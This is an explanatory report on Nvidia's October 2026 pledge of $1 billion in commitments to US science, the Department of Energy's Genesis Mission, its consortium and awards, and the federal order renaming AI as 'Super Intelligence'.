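# Nvidia's $1 billion pledge to US science and Washington's push for AI-driven research

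## What did Nvidia promise in October 2026?

On 8 October 2026 Nvidia, the American company whose chips run most large artificial intelligence (AI) models, promised to support scientific research in the United States with commitments it values at $1 billion over five years. It made the pledge at a White House science summit in Washington, as an industry partner in the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up research with AI. The White House announced smaller pledges from ten other companies the same day. Nvidia said its commitments would support university research, quantum computing, and cloud providers that serve the government. It did not break down the sum, and it seems to have named no recipient since.

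### The chips and the agencies

Nvidia's main product is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. The company claims on its home page, *World Leader in AI Computing*, that it invented the GPU. GPUs were first made for video games, which have to calculate the colours of millions of pixels many times a second. A GPU does this with thousands of small arithmetic units working at the same time. The central processor of an ordinary computer has far fewer units, but each is faster and more versatile.

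Neural networks, the kind of program behind nearly all current AI, need the same sort of arithmetic. A layer of a network turns a list of numbers x into another list y. Each output is a weighted sum of the inputs, yᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼxⱼ, and training adjusts the weights W until the outputs are good. The sums in a layer don't depend on one another, so a GPU can work on many of them at once. A layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs takes 100 million multiplications per pass, and a large model has dozens of layers.

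As a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes six arithmetic operations per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. For a fairly small model, with 7 billion weights and 2 trillion training tokens, that comes to about 8 × 10²² operations. One GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would need between six and seven years. A hundred of them would need about three and a half weeks, without interruptions. So a university group that wants to train even a modest model needs time on a cluster. Much research unrelated to language models does too. Simulations of weather, molecules or fusion plasma update millions of cells or atoms at every time step, which also suits GPUs.

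Much of the country's scientific computing is done at the US Department of Energy's (DOE) 17 national laboratories. They grew out of the wartime project to build the atomic bomb, and contractors, often universities, run nearly all of them for the government. They house equipment too large for a single university, such as particle accelerators, X-ray sources and some of the world's fastest supercomputers. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, says they employ 40,000 scientists and engineers (EconoTimes, *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects*, 2026).

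Nvidia has worked with these laboratories for more than two decades. In 2025 Nvidia and the software company Oracle agreed to build the department's largest supercomputer for science at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago. Argonne's director, Paul Kearns, said in Nvidia's announcement that the system would connect to experimental facilities such as the Advanced Photon Source, which produces intense X-rays for studying materials. This work predates the pledge, and nobody has said whether any of it counts towards the $1 billion.

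The other government body involved is the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which Michael Kratsios directs. It advises the president on science and coordinates research policy across federal agencies. Agencies such as DOE and the National Science Foundation award research grants, so when OSTP announces a science initiative, the money usually comes from another agency's budget.

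### Cash, goods, credits and shares

A company can "commit" a sum to science in several ways, and they are worth very different things to a scientist.

Cash is the most flexible form of contribution. A university can spend it on a doctoral student's salary, a microscope, or chips from one of the donor's rivals. An in-kind contribution consists of goods or services, which the giver assigns a money value. A chip maker can count a donated server at the price a customer would pay, although it cost less to make. Compute credits, which are vouchers for time on a provider's computers, are also in-kind contributions. They normally work only with the provider that issued them, often expire, and cannot pay wages.

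An equity investment is a purchase of shares, not a gift. The investor owns part of the company and may get its money back with a profit. Nvidia makes many such investments. In October 2026 it put $3 billion into a share offering by Meta, the owner of Facebook. The financial news site 24/7 Wall St. pointed out in *NVIDIA Invests $3 Billion in Meta* (2026) that the deal gave Nvidia a stake in one of its own customers, while Meta committed to installing more of Nvidia's hardware.

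Single projects often mix these forms. In August 2025 Nvidia joined the National Science Foundation and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute, in a project to build open AI models for scientists. Nextgov's *NVIDIA, NSF join forces with nonprofit to bring AI to scientific research* (2025) reported that Nvidia would provide HGX B300 servers and its AI Enterprise software, as well as $77 million. Those details made clear who was getting what. The October 2026 pledge is more than ten times as large and came with far less detail.

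### The announcement

Nvidia announced "commitments valued at $1 billion over the next five years", the news agency dpa-AFX reported in *NVIDIA Commits $1 Bln To Advance U.S. Science Over Five Years* (2026). A pledge made entirely in cash would not need the words "valued at", so a good part of the total may consist of things other than money that someone has to price.

Nvidia made the pledge at an event called "Science: A New Golden Age", where OSTP marked an expansion of the Genesis Mission before an audience of officials, industry leaders and scientists. Nvidia wants to strengthen quantum computing, healthcare and energy security, according to *Nvidia commits $1 billion to US science over five years* (Constantin, 2026). Quantum computers use the physics of very small systems to do certain calculations that ordinary machines cannot do in a reasonable time, but existing ones still make too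 many errors for most practical work.

The three uses cut across those fields. Nvidia will support research at American universities, invest in American leadership in quantum computing, and support cloud providers, which rent out computing over the internet, where they serve government needs. *英伟达拟5年投入10亿美元* (2026), a report by Yang Chen (杨宸) for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, goes a little further than other accounts on the university strand, describing it as helping institutions obtain computing power and "super intelligence" infrastructure. If Yang is right, universities should expect computing time more than grants.

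Jensen Huang, Nvidia's founder and chief executive, credited President Trump's Genesis Mission with launching a new golden age of American discovery. He said that Nvidia, with a "$1 billion investment", was "putting advanced Super Intelligence in the hands of America's scientists". ("Super Intelligence" has been the federal government's official name for AI since late September 2026.) He expected breakthroughs in medicine, energy and materials to come faster as a result, although materials are not among the three fields that Nvidia picked out. He ended by talking about industrial leadership and jobs, and did not mention quantum computing, which is one of the pledge's three uses.

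News coverage also repeated the word "investment". Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA's $1 Billion Plan Aims To Supercharge America's AI Science Race*, wrote that Nvidia was "bankrolling" public research infrastructure and described how it had allocated "the money". Constantin reported that Nvidia itself had set the value, but also described the pledge as money. The Chinese news agency Cailian Press (财联社), in *英伟达承诺5年投入10亿美元助力美国“超级智能”* (2026), came closer to Nvidia's wording by referring to "resources" worth $1 billion.

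Nvidia mentioned two other things that could be mistaken for part of the pledge. It collaborates on some of the research projects for which DOE announced second-phase Genesis Mission awards that day, in quantum computing, fusion, accelerator design and microelectronics. Those awards are federal money, totaling $159 million according to *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026). Nvidia also invited scientists to collaborate with it on research using its computing resources. For researchers seeking a share of the $1 billion, that invitation is about the most practical part of the announcement.

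### The White House's version

The White House published its own account the same day in a fact sheet, *Trump Administration Announces the Most Ambitious Set of Science Initiatives This Century* (2026), which groups Nvidia's $1 billion with other companies' contributions. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis*, reported from the White House announcement that eleven partners would give the Genesis Mission Consortium "AI tools and compute credits" worth $2.4 billion, with Nvidia's $1 billion as the largest item. Companies work with the government on the programme through the consortium, which dates from February 2026.

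The amount is the same in both versions, so neither can describe only part of the other. For both to be true, every dollar of the pledge would have to take the form of tools or credits for the consortium and also support a university, quantum computing or a cloud provider.

This works well enough for universities, since Nvidia could issue credits through the consortium for academic researchers to spend. It is harder to apply to quantum computing. Nvidia makes software for designing and simulating quantum machines, and free access to it would count as a tool. But Nvidia's talk of investing in American quantum leadership could equally mean buying shares in quantum start-ups, which would not help a consortium of researchers.

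The White House's label, "AI tools and compute credits", fits the cloud providers worst of all, because they normally issue compute credits themselves. If Nvidia supports them with cheap chips, engineering help or capital, scientists gain no computing time unless the companies pass the benefit on. Nvidia may plan to pay for capacity at its cloud partners, which could then issue credits to Genesis Mission projects. That would largely reconcile the two accounts, but neither Nvidia nor the White House has described such an arrangement. It is at least as likely that the White House needed one label for eleven different offers and used one that was close enough for most of them.

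If the White House description is accurate, nearly all of the pledge is in-kind and goes to researchers, but if Nvidia's is accurate, some of it may be ordinary commercial investment in the company's own customers.

### What Nvidia left out

Nvidia did not say how the $1 billion divides among the three uses, as Constantin noted, and Lilly also found no itemised account. Universities could get $900 million or $50 million. Nvidia also gave no schedule beyond "over the next five years". An even spread would make $200 million a year, but most of the value could instead arrive in 2031, almost three years after the current presidential term ends.

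Nvidia has not said whether it valued a GPU-hour at its list price, the discounted price that large customers actually pay, or the cost to the company that supplies it. These amounts can differ widely. It also has not said whether the total includes things it would have done anyway, such as existing collaborations with the laboratories or its usual academic discounts.

It is also unclear whether the pledge binds Nvidia. "Commitments" can mean signed contracts or a statement of intent. Intent seems the safer reading for now, because without named recipients it is hard to see who could enforce a contract.

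### Since October

Nvidia's Washington conference on 1 December 2026 was an obvious opportunity to provide some of these details. The company's main press release from the conference opens with a five-point summary covering power grids, wireless networks, robots, healthcare and quantum computing. Some of the items are in fields the pledge covers. One is a collaboration on autonomous medical robots with the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health, a federal agency that funds medical research, and another is an advance in correcting quantum computers' errors. The summary does not connect either of them with the $1 billion, and it gives no recipients or terms.

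A company blog post the next day featured both Gil and Ian Buck, Nvidia's vice president for hyperscale and high-performance computing. According to EconoTimes, the post said Nvidia had committed $1 billion in "computing resources, staff and expertise" over five years. This is the most specific description of the pledge so far, and it suggests in-kind support. It matches neither October version, because staff time is not a compute credit and nothing in the phrase suggests capital for quantum companies or cloud providers.

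It is also unclear whether the $1 billion includes the time Nvidia's engineers spend on Genesis Mission projects. Buck said that the company takes part in more than 170 of the mission's first-phase projects and in all 14 of its second-phase challenges.

The oddest detail is that EconoTimes dates Nvidia's commitment to July, three months before the summit. On 22 July, DOE named the first Genesis Mission projects, nearly 300 of them, in *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). But Cailian Press reports that the department put the combined commitments of all its partners at just over $800 million that day, which is less than the $1 billion attributed to Nvidia alone.

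The simplest explanation is that Nvidia or EconoTimes made a mistake, but the later totals point to another possibility. According to the December post, 70 partners, including Nvidia, have committed $2.5 billion in all. If October's $2.4 billion had all been in addition to July's $800 million, the total would be at least $3.2 billion. So unless the department and Nvidia were counting different things, about $700 million of what the White House announced in October had already been counted in July. Some of that could be Nvidia's, in which case the company made a smaller pledge in the summer and raised it to $1 billion for the summit.

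## What is the Genesis Mission, and what part do companies play in it?

The Genesis Mission is meant to connect the government's scientific data, supercomputers and laboratories to AI models. The Department of Energy (DOE) runs it, and companies provide many of the chips, models and programs. The mission grew from a presidential order to 297 projects in less than a year. Most of the federal money whose source is clear is money DOE already had.

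### The order of November 2025

President Trump created the mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. An executive order binds federal agencies, but only Congress can give them money. Many of the instructions in the order's official text, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), therefore apply only "subject to available appropriations".

Trump made the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, responsible for carrying out the mission, and gave general leadership of it to the president's science adviser, Kratsios, who also heads OSTP. Gil is the mission's director. The order compares the mission to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and officials also likened the mission's scale to the Apollo programme (McKenzie, 2025, *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI*). The Manhattan Project cost roughly $30 billion in today's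 money, several times what the government has announced for the Genesis Mission.

Trump's main instruction to DOE was to build the American Science and Security Platform, also known as the Genesis Mission Platform. Federal laboratories have collected scientific data for decades, but a researcher who wants to train a model on it has to find it, get permission to use it, convert the formats and find a large enough computer. The platform is meant to put all of this in one place. DOE is to combine its supercomputers with commercial cloud computing and add both open and proprietary datasets. It is also to provide foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data that users can adapt to particular tasks. The platform is also to include AI agents, which are programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, and automated laboratories where robots do the experiments.

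These parts are meant to work as a loop. In a search for a better battery material, for example, a model trained on past measurements could propose a thousand compounds. A supercomputer would simulate them and rule most out. An agent would then plan experiments on the rest, robots would make and test samples, and the measurements would go back into the dataset to improve the next round of proposals. Versions of all these steps already exist. Connecting them is harder because laboratories record data in different ways and have different security rules.

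Trump set the deadlines in days from the signing of the order. They work out as follows:

| Date | What the Energy Secretary had to do by then |
|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 | List at least 20 national challenges for the mission |
| 22 February 2026 | Identify available computing, including what companies could offer |
| 24 March 2026 | Choose the first data and models, and plan how to add data from universities, companies and other agencies |
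| 22 July 2026 | Review the laboratories' capacity for robotic experiments directed by AI |
| 21 August 2026 | Try to demonstrate a first working version of the platform on at least one challenge |
| 24 November 2026 | Send the president the first annual report |

The Department of Energy published its list of challenges on 12 February in *Energy Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges* (2026). The August deadline was soft, since the secretary only had to "seek to demonstrate" a working platform. Wilkinson reported that Gil promised "platform instantiations this year and on an ongoing basis", which sounds more like a series of partial releases than one finished system.

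The order has no numerical target, but DOE added a goal: within ten years, American research and engineering should be twice as productive and have twice the impact, which takes growth of about 7.2% a year. DOE does not seem to have said how it will measure this. Papers and patents are easy to count, but AI makes them easier to write, so their number could double without any more discoveries. In October 2026 DOE launched an initiative in metascience, the study of how research itself works, to advance the goal, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Ushering in a Golden Age of American Science* (2026). The initiative may produce a measure, though nearly a year of the decade had passed before it began.

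### What DOE and the companies offer each other

On 18 December 2025 the Department of Energy (DOE) announced memorandums of understanding with 24 organisations, nearly all of them companies. Those listed in *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) include Nvidia, several of its competitors in AI chips (AMD, Intel, Cerebras and Groq), the large cloud providers, and the model developers OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

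A memorandum of understanding records what two parties intend to do, and usually obliges neither to spend anything. The bar for getting one was low. Signatories had either expressed interest when DOE asked for information or already had a relevant project with the department or its laboratories. DOE attached a promise that products made for the mission would be "architecture-agnostic", meaning they should not depend on one manufacturer's chips. That promise may be hard to keep, since scientists tend to write programs for the machines they have.

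According to Nvidia, its memorandum covers areas including manufacturing, robotics, nuclear fission, fusion, quantum computing and open-source AI. The company said it would offer DOE services to integrate the platform. It already had open science models to contribute, such as the Apollo family, which covers weather forecasting, fluid flow and structural mechanics.

DOE has decades of measurements from particle accelerators and fusion experiments, which are harder for technology companies to get elsewhere than text from the internet. Its laboratories also employ people who can tell whether a model's answer makes physical sense. In broad terms, the companies provide computing, software and engineers in exchange for the government's data, facilities and scientific expertise.

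Later contracts set the binding terms, and Trump told DOE to prepare standard versions. These include cooperative research and development agreements, under which a company and a federal laboratory share staff, equipment and results, and separate agreements on data use and model sharing.

### The consortium

The Genesis Mission Consortium is a permanent body for these relationships. DOE launched it on 9 February 2026, and TechWerx, an intermediary run by the non-profit institute RTI International, administers it. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2026), the consortium helps applicants find partners and acts as a single access point for members "and their resources". Donated tools and compute credits would presumably pass through that access point.

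Members also run working groups on AI models, data standards, computing infrastructure and robotics. Data standards determine which products work with the platform without modification, so a company that helps write them can at least make sure that its own products do.

By July 2026 the consortium comprised all 17 national laboratories, five National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) sites, and 41 companies, non-profits and philanthropic organisations. The NNSA is the part of DOE that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy (2026) said it was only then widening its engagement to universities, although it had said at the launch that the consortium included academic institutions.

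The figure of more than $800 million in partner support comes from the same announcement. DOE described the support as a mix of computing, credits, access to AI models, cloud infrastructure, expertise, research partnerships and "direct funding". So at least some partners were giving money in July, although the White House later described the October pledges only as tools and credits. DOE called the sums "reported commitments", which suggests that the partners set the values themselves.

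Applicants don't have to join the consortium to win a Genesis Mission award, and winning one doesn't make them members. Joining does have an administrative advantage, because DOE can fund members through "other transactions", agreements exempt from many of the usual rules for federal grants and contracts.

### The first awards

DOE made its first awards, worth more than $320 million, on 10 December 2025, just over two weeks after the order. They paid for the core of the platform, including the American Science Cloud, which hosts models and data for researchers, and the Transformational AI Models Consortium, a group of research teams that builds scientific models with DOE's data. This consortium is separate from the Genesis Mission Consortium. DOE also funded 14 robotics and automation projects and made 37 awards for preparing data and developing models.

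The speed is easier to understand given that the Department of Energy (DOE) was spending money it already had under a new heading. According to the department's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025), the money came from the "Working Families Tax Cut" and other DOE appropriations. The "Working Families Tax Cut" is the administration's name for the July 2025 tax and spending law, which Trump signed more than four months before he created the Genesis Mission.

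The open competition began on 17 March 2026 with a call for proposals, the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2026). DOE offered $293.76 million "in prior and current fiscal year funds" for research in 21 topics, and divided the competition into two phases:

- In Phase I, small teams get $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months to show that AI improves a particular piece of research. DOE reviews them after six months and ends the projects that it does not select to continue.
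- In Phase II, large teams get three to five times as much per year for three years.

According to the Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026), a Phase II project should receive between $6 million and $15 million over three years. The low end is $2 million a year, three times the smallest Phase I award, which is about $667,000 when scaled up from nine months to a year. The high end is $5 million a year, five times the largest Phase I award of $1 million a year. Only "a small fraction" of the Phase I teams will advance to Phase II.

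Teams seeking a large Genesis Mission award, given in Phase II, must include both a company and a laboratory. DOE strongly encourages them to add a university partner but does not require one. A Phase I team needs partners from at least two of three groups: DOE laboratories and research facilities, industry, and universities together with non-profits. It can therefore apply without a company.

However, companies receive fairly little of the money. DOE expected the companies on a project to get up to 20% of its budget between them. A company that takes federal money must also cover at least 20% of the cost of its own research, and for demonstration or commercial work, at least half the total cost comes from outside the government. If companies had received the full 20% of the $293.76 million, they would have shared about $59 million. It seems unlikely that Nvidia would pledge $1 billion for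 a share of that, so it must have other reasons for taking part.

### The expansion of July 2026

DOE announced the winners at a summit on 22 July 2026. It chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*), or about one in 18. In June, the department's chief of staff, Carl Coe, said a major DOE research call usually draws a few hundred responses, according to MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects*. The breadth of the call probably attracted more applicants, and pressure on federal science budgets elsewhere may have too.

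Universities lead 168 of the 278 projects, Department of Energy laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits four. Companies are partners in many of the projects, however, and the department reported that they make up 157 of the 342 participating institutions, more than any other group. Universities account for 142.

The largest award went to Prometheus, a project led by Idaho National Laboratory that aims to halve both the development time and the operating cost of nuclear reactors. It will receive $60 million over three years, according to Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026). That is four times the top of DOE's range for Phase II awards.

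Kratsios announced on the same day that federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to the mission. 财联社 (Cailian Press) reported that more than 15 agencies were involved, so the Genesis Mission was no longer only a DOE programme. DOE's call covered less than 6% of the total, so the $5 billion can't be the budget for the 278 projects. Divided equally, it would give each of them about $18 million, but nearly all were small projects with a ceiling of $750,000.

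It is fairly clear that DOE's part of the $5 billion was not new, because the call drew on money from past and current budgets. There is less evidence about the other agencies' parts. The federal fiscal year runs from October to September, so by late July Congress had already decided the 2026 budget but had not yet settled the one for 2027. The $5 billion could therefore consist of existing funds that agencies assigned to the mission, or of spending they hoped to make from future budgets. Kratsios's announcement could not add to either. In a report released at about the same time, the White House was still asking agencies to "fully fund" the mission, which suggests the funding was not secure.

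So probably very little of the sum was new federal money. Agencies may have moved some of it into AI research from other work, in which case other research lost that money to the Genesis Mission.

### The White House's plan for science

That report was OSTP's *Science: A New Golden Age*, and the October summit took its name from it. It covers the whole federal research system, which distributes about $200 billion a year. OSTP presented it as the first full rethinking of that system since 1945, when the engineer Vannevar Bush wrote *Science: The Endless Frontier*, which helped establish large-scale federal support for research after the Second World War.

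OSTP wants more of the money to go to individual scientists and less to established institutions, according to IANS's *White House unveils science funding overhaul* (2026). OSTP also wants more use of prizes and more programmes modelled on the Advanced Research Projects Agencies, whose managers have wide freedom to back risky projects.

Its most unusual proposals concern peer review, in which other scientists judge applications for funding. OSTP argues that panels that look for consensus favour safe, incremental work. Suppose four reviewers score two applications out of five. All four give the first a four. Two give the second a five because they think it brilliant, and two give it a one because they think it will fail. The first wins, with an average of four against three. A "golden ticket" would let one reviewer who loved the second application have it funded anyway.

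This deals with a weakness of averaging reviewers' scores. If most risky projects fail and a few succeed spectacularly, disagreement among reviewers may even be a good sign. The drawback is that one person's enthusiasm, or friendship with the applicant, counts for more. How serious that is depends on how many tickets there are and whether reviewers must justify their choices publicly. DOE's Office of Science announced a pilot in October 2026, which should provide some evidence if DOE also tracks similar proposals that did not get a ticket.

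The plan centres on AI. OSTP wants agencies to support foundation models for particular sciences and automated laboratories in which AI proposes hypotheses, runs experiments and analyses the results. It told agencies with research budgets of at least $3 billion to submit plans within 90 days and to reflect its priorities in their budget proposals for fiscal 2028.

Outside observers saw the distribution of funding as the main issue. The Atlantic Council's *How will Trump's new science strategy change US research?* (2026) warned that there could be disruptive changes in which scientists, groups and projects the government supports. Stan said the plan would shift money from universities towards individual scientists and AI-ready research systems.

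These two aims do not fit together very well. OSTP wants to help individual scientists with unconventional ideas, but they cannot apply to the Genesis Mission alone. DOE funds teams from several institutions and requires those seeking large awards to include a company. DOE does support individuals through other programmes, such as the 67 early-career awards it announced in October. But as more of the research budget moves into the Genesis Mission, more of it goes to people who are good at assembling partners.

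### The awards of October 2026

On 8 October 2026, the day of Nvidia's pledge, DOE announced 12 more Phase II projects and six more Phase I projects. The Phase II projects will receive an average of $13.25 million each, near the top of the planned range. All 12 Phase II teams must have applied for that phase directly, because July's winners could not yet have reached their six-month reviews. DOE allowed direct applications from teams that had already achieved the goals of a Phase I project.

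These awards also show how much the programme depends on future budgets. The 12 projects cost $159 million and Prometheus $60 million. Even if every small project receives only the $500,000 minimum, the awards total at least $360 million, well above the $293.76 million in the call. DOE warned applicants that money for later years would depend on Congress.

Nvidia said it was collaborating on some of the new projects, in four fields. It did not name the projects, and the Department of Energy's short descriptions name the leading institutions but not Nvidia. But the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) includes a good match for each field.

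| Field | Project | Leader | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion | Digital twin for SPARC | Commonwealth Fusion Systems | Simulate a fusion demonstration device and improve its operation |
| Accelerator design | MOAT-Core | Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory | Build a shared AI platform to design and run particle accelerators |
| Microelectronics | AXESS | Fermilab | Design chips quickly for space, high radiation and extreme cold |
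| Quantum computing | ASQC | Harvard University | Fit error correction to the needs of scientific calculations |

A digital twin is a detailed simulation that takes in measurements from a real machine, so operators can test a setting on a computer before risking the equipment. Digital twins need a great deal of computing, as do the simulations used to design accelerators and chips, so Nvidia's interest in these projects is unsurprising.

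The matches look more likely because Ian Buck said, as EconoTimes reported in December, that Nvidia takes part in all 14 second-phase challenges. If he was counting projects, Nvidia is involved in all 12 of the large October awards, including those on subjects it had not mentioned, such as RNA and geothermal energy.

DOE gives a total of 297 projects, but the 278 from July and the 18 from October add up to 296. Buck's count of 14 second-phase projects is also one higher than the 13 made up of Prometheus and the 12 large October awards. One more large award between July and October would explain both gaps.

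### From federal award to computing time

The Harvard-led quantum project, ASQC, for example, combines a university, AI and one of the three uses of Nvidia's pledge. The basic units of a quantum computer, called qubits, are easily disturbed. Error correction spreads one unit of information over many qubits, so that an ordinary computer can work out from repeated checks which of them have gone wrong. The computer has to do this fast, and GPUs can help. They can also help researchers simulate different error-correction schemes before building them.

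DOE's rules required the project's team to include at least one national laboratory and one company, each of which had to contribute ideas even if it took no federal money. Nvidia may have been the only company on the team or one of several. Harvard had to send a letter of intent by 1 May 2026 and the full application by 19 May.

DOE chose the winners after a review of scientific merit. Officials could also weigh wider considerations, and in April they added "availability of computational resources" to the list. This meant DOE could turn down a good proposal because there were not enough computers to run it. Donated computing could therefore affect how many projects DOE supports, as well as how fast they run.

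Companies have no formal say in the selection, but they have some influence beforehand because a large team is ineligible if it cannot find a willing company. If companies prefer projects that suit their products, some proposals will never reach DOE's reviewers.

In July DOE told the winning teams that it could still cancel negotiations with any of them before issuing an award, so selection did not guarantee money. Once the terms are settled, DOE pays its national laboratories directly under their existing contracts. It prefers to fund the rest of the team through a single award to the leader, so Harvard would normally receive that money and pass on the other partners' shares.

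The researchers can then use the Genesis Mission Platform. In July DOE promised its winners access to AI agents, to models and software from industry, and to powerful computers at the national laboratories and partner facilities. A Harvard physicist might train a model on one of DOE's supercomputers and use a company's credits for smaller experiments. The least clear part of the process is how teams get a share of the donated computing. DOE, TechWerx or the donor could choose which teams get it, and a donor that chose the teams would have much more control over the research than one that only handed over its credits.

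Who owns the results depends on the type of result and the contract. Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, universities can usually keep the patents on inventions they make with federal grants, while the government gets a free licence. A large company normally needs a waiver from DOE to do the same. Agreements known as "other transactions" can depart from these rules. Trump instructed DOE to set clear policies on ownership, including for inventions from AI-directed experiments, where it can be hard to say who the inventor is.

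The government gets "unlimited rights" to data and AI models, according to Govly, a website that tracks federal tenders. In federal contracts this normally means that the government can use the material for any purpose and share it with others, although the developer may still own it. Govly's summary warrants some caution, because it also describes foreign participation as generally prohibited, while the Department of Energy (DOE) allows foreign institutions to join teams but not lead them. DOE published sample agreements with the call and negotiates the final terms with each team. The partners also have to divide the rights among themselves. Climate Solutions Law (2026), a legal blog, advised applicants to address that, along with rules for handling data.

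The American Science Cloud is open to companies as well as to laboratories and other research partners. Trump ordered DOE to vet outside users and to apply the rules on classified information, privacy and exports. Nvidia's engineers could therefore work with some of the federal data and, if the team agrees, with Harvard's own measurements. The data-use agreement a company signs would determine whether it could also use such data to improve its commercial models. Universities would do well to read those terms before they accept free computing.

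## Why does the pledge speak of "super intelligence"?

Nvidia used the phrase because the US government had renamed AI nine days earlier. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence". The order did not change what the term covers, and it does not apply to companies. But Nvidia made the pledge at a White House event, and that same day Trump declared that anyone still using the old name was "THE ENEMY", according to Raw Story's *Trump's rebrand escapade hits 'enemy' speedbump within the White House* (2026), which relayed a report by Axios. Nvidia did not have to drop "AI" elsewhere, and its home page still has it in the title.

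### The order of 29 September

Trump called for the new name on 22 September, according to *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* (Walker, 2026). Speaking at the United Nations that day, he argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and "super" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes. Trump's order that US agencies use the new name cites no other consultation, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026).

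A week after the speech, Trump had lunch with technology executives at the White House and signed the order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Agencies must now use the new term in official letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents. The change does not apply to existing regulations, government contracts, grants or historical records, according to Open Magazine's *Artificial No More, Donald Trump Renames AI 'Super Intelligence'*. Laws also keep their wording, because only Congress can amend them.

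Trump's November 2025 order founding the Genesis Mission and DOE's March 2026 call for proposals still use the term "AI", but DOE announced the October awards as advancing "Super Intelligence".

Trump's stated reason is that the technology no longer fits the name "artificial intelligence", which the computer scientist John McCarthy used in a 1955 proposal for a research workshop at Dartmouth College. Trump argued in the order that the best current systems "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence". This is a fair description of those systems, but a weaker argument against the word "artificial", which means that people made a thing, however good it is. The argument also applies only to the most capable models, while the order renames all of AI, including programs that have hardly changed in 20 years.

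### What the new term covers

Trump's order defines SI as whatever already counts as AI under section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code, the official collection of federal laws. Congress adopted that definition in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which became law in January 2021. Its main sentence matches one that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, agreed on in 2019.

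To qualify, a system must be "machine-based" and work towards objectives that humans have defined. It must also be able to "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments", according to the law as quoted in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). The law also describes such systems as taking in information from machines and people, turning it into models by automated analysis, and using the models to work out options.

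There is no minimum level of ability. An email filter that learns to recognise spam qualifies, and so does a program that recommends films.

Yang Chen reported that the pledge would help universities obtain "super intelligence" infrastructure. Under the legal definition, this means infrastructure for machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of human goals. In practice, it consists of GPUs, the servers and networks around them, storage and software, which a university would have called an AI cluster before the order.

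Read the same way, Huang's line about putting "advanced Super Intelligence" in scientists' hands is about advanced AI. "Advanced" has no legal definition here, so scientists can't tell from it which models or chips to expect.

In Trump's own orders, at least, "super intelligence" is an exact substitute for "AI". In January 2025 he signed an order on AI policy, printed in the Federal Register (2025), that defined "AI" by citing the same paragraph of the US Code.

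### The older meaning

Outside the federal government, "superintelligence" is normally one word and refers to something much rarer. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far outdo any person at every intellectual activity, including designing better machines. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the modern word with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which defines it as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Technology executives still use it much the same way. Guy Zidkia, who runs mylo AI, told Giella that it surpasses "the best human minds across virtually every field".

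A university biology group, for example, might well use donated GPUs to train or run a model that predicts the shape of proteins. The model takes a protein's sequence of amino acids and outputs a position in space for each atom. Researchers train it on proteins whose shapes they have already measured.

This model meets the federal definition of Super Intelligence. It runs on a machine, people set its objective, and it makes predictions. Those predictions influence a real environment when a laboratory uses them to decide which proteins to make and test.

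The model falls far short of superintelligence as Bostrom defines it. It may be better than any biologist at predicting a shape from a sequence, but it cannot plan the experiment, detect a contaminated sample or write up the result. Bostrom discussed this kind of case in his book, using the example of a chess program that beats people only at chess.

Nvidia's pledge was about computers for universities, so the company could keep its promise in full without giving anyone access to superintelligence in the older sense. Readers who know only that sense could easily think otherwise, especially since AI companies use it when they talk about their plans. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently warned that it is hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field.

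The overlap could cause trouble in legislation. In early December, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont called on Congress to ban superintelligence. He clearly meant the older sense of the word, but a ban that used the federal definition would also cover the protein model and the spam filter.

### The accord that Huang signed

Huang's name appears on a document from 29 September that is easy to confuse with the order because its subtitle is the order's title. Stanciuc reported that Trump had posted the two pages, subtitled "Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence". Below Trump's signature were those of Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI.

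But an executive order needs only the president's signature. Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reported that the executives signed a separate accord, and Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, also distinguished the order from the accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that six companies signed the accord, which matches the six names on the page. Huang almost certainly signed the accord, and its use of the order's title probably caused the confusion between the two.

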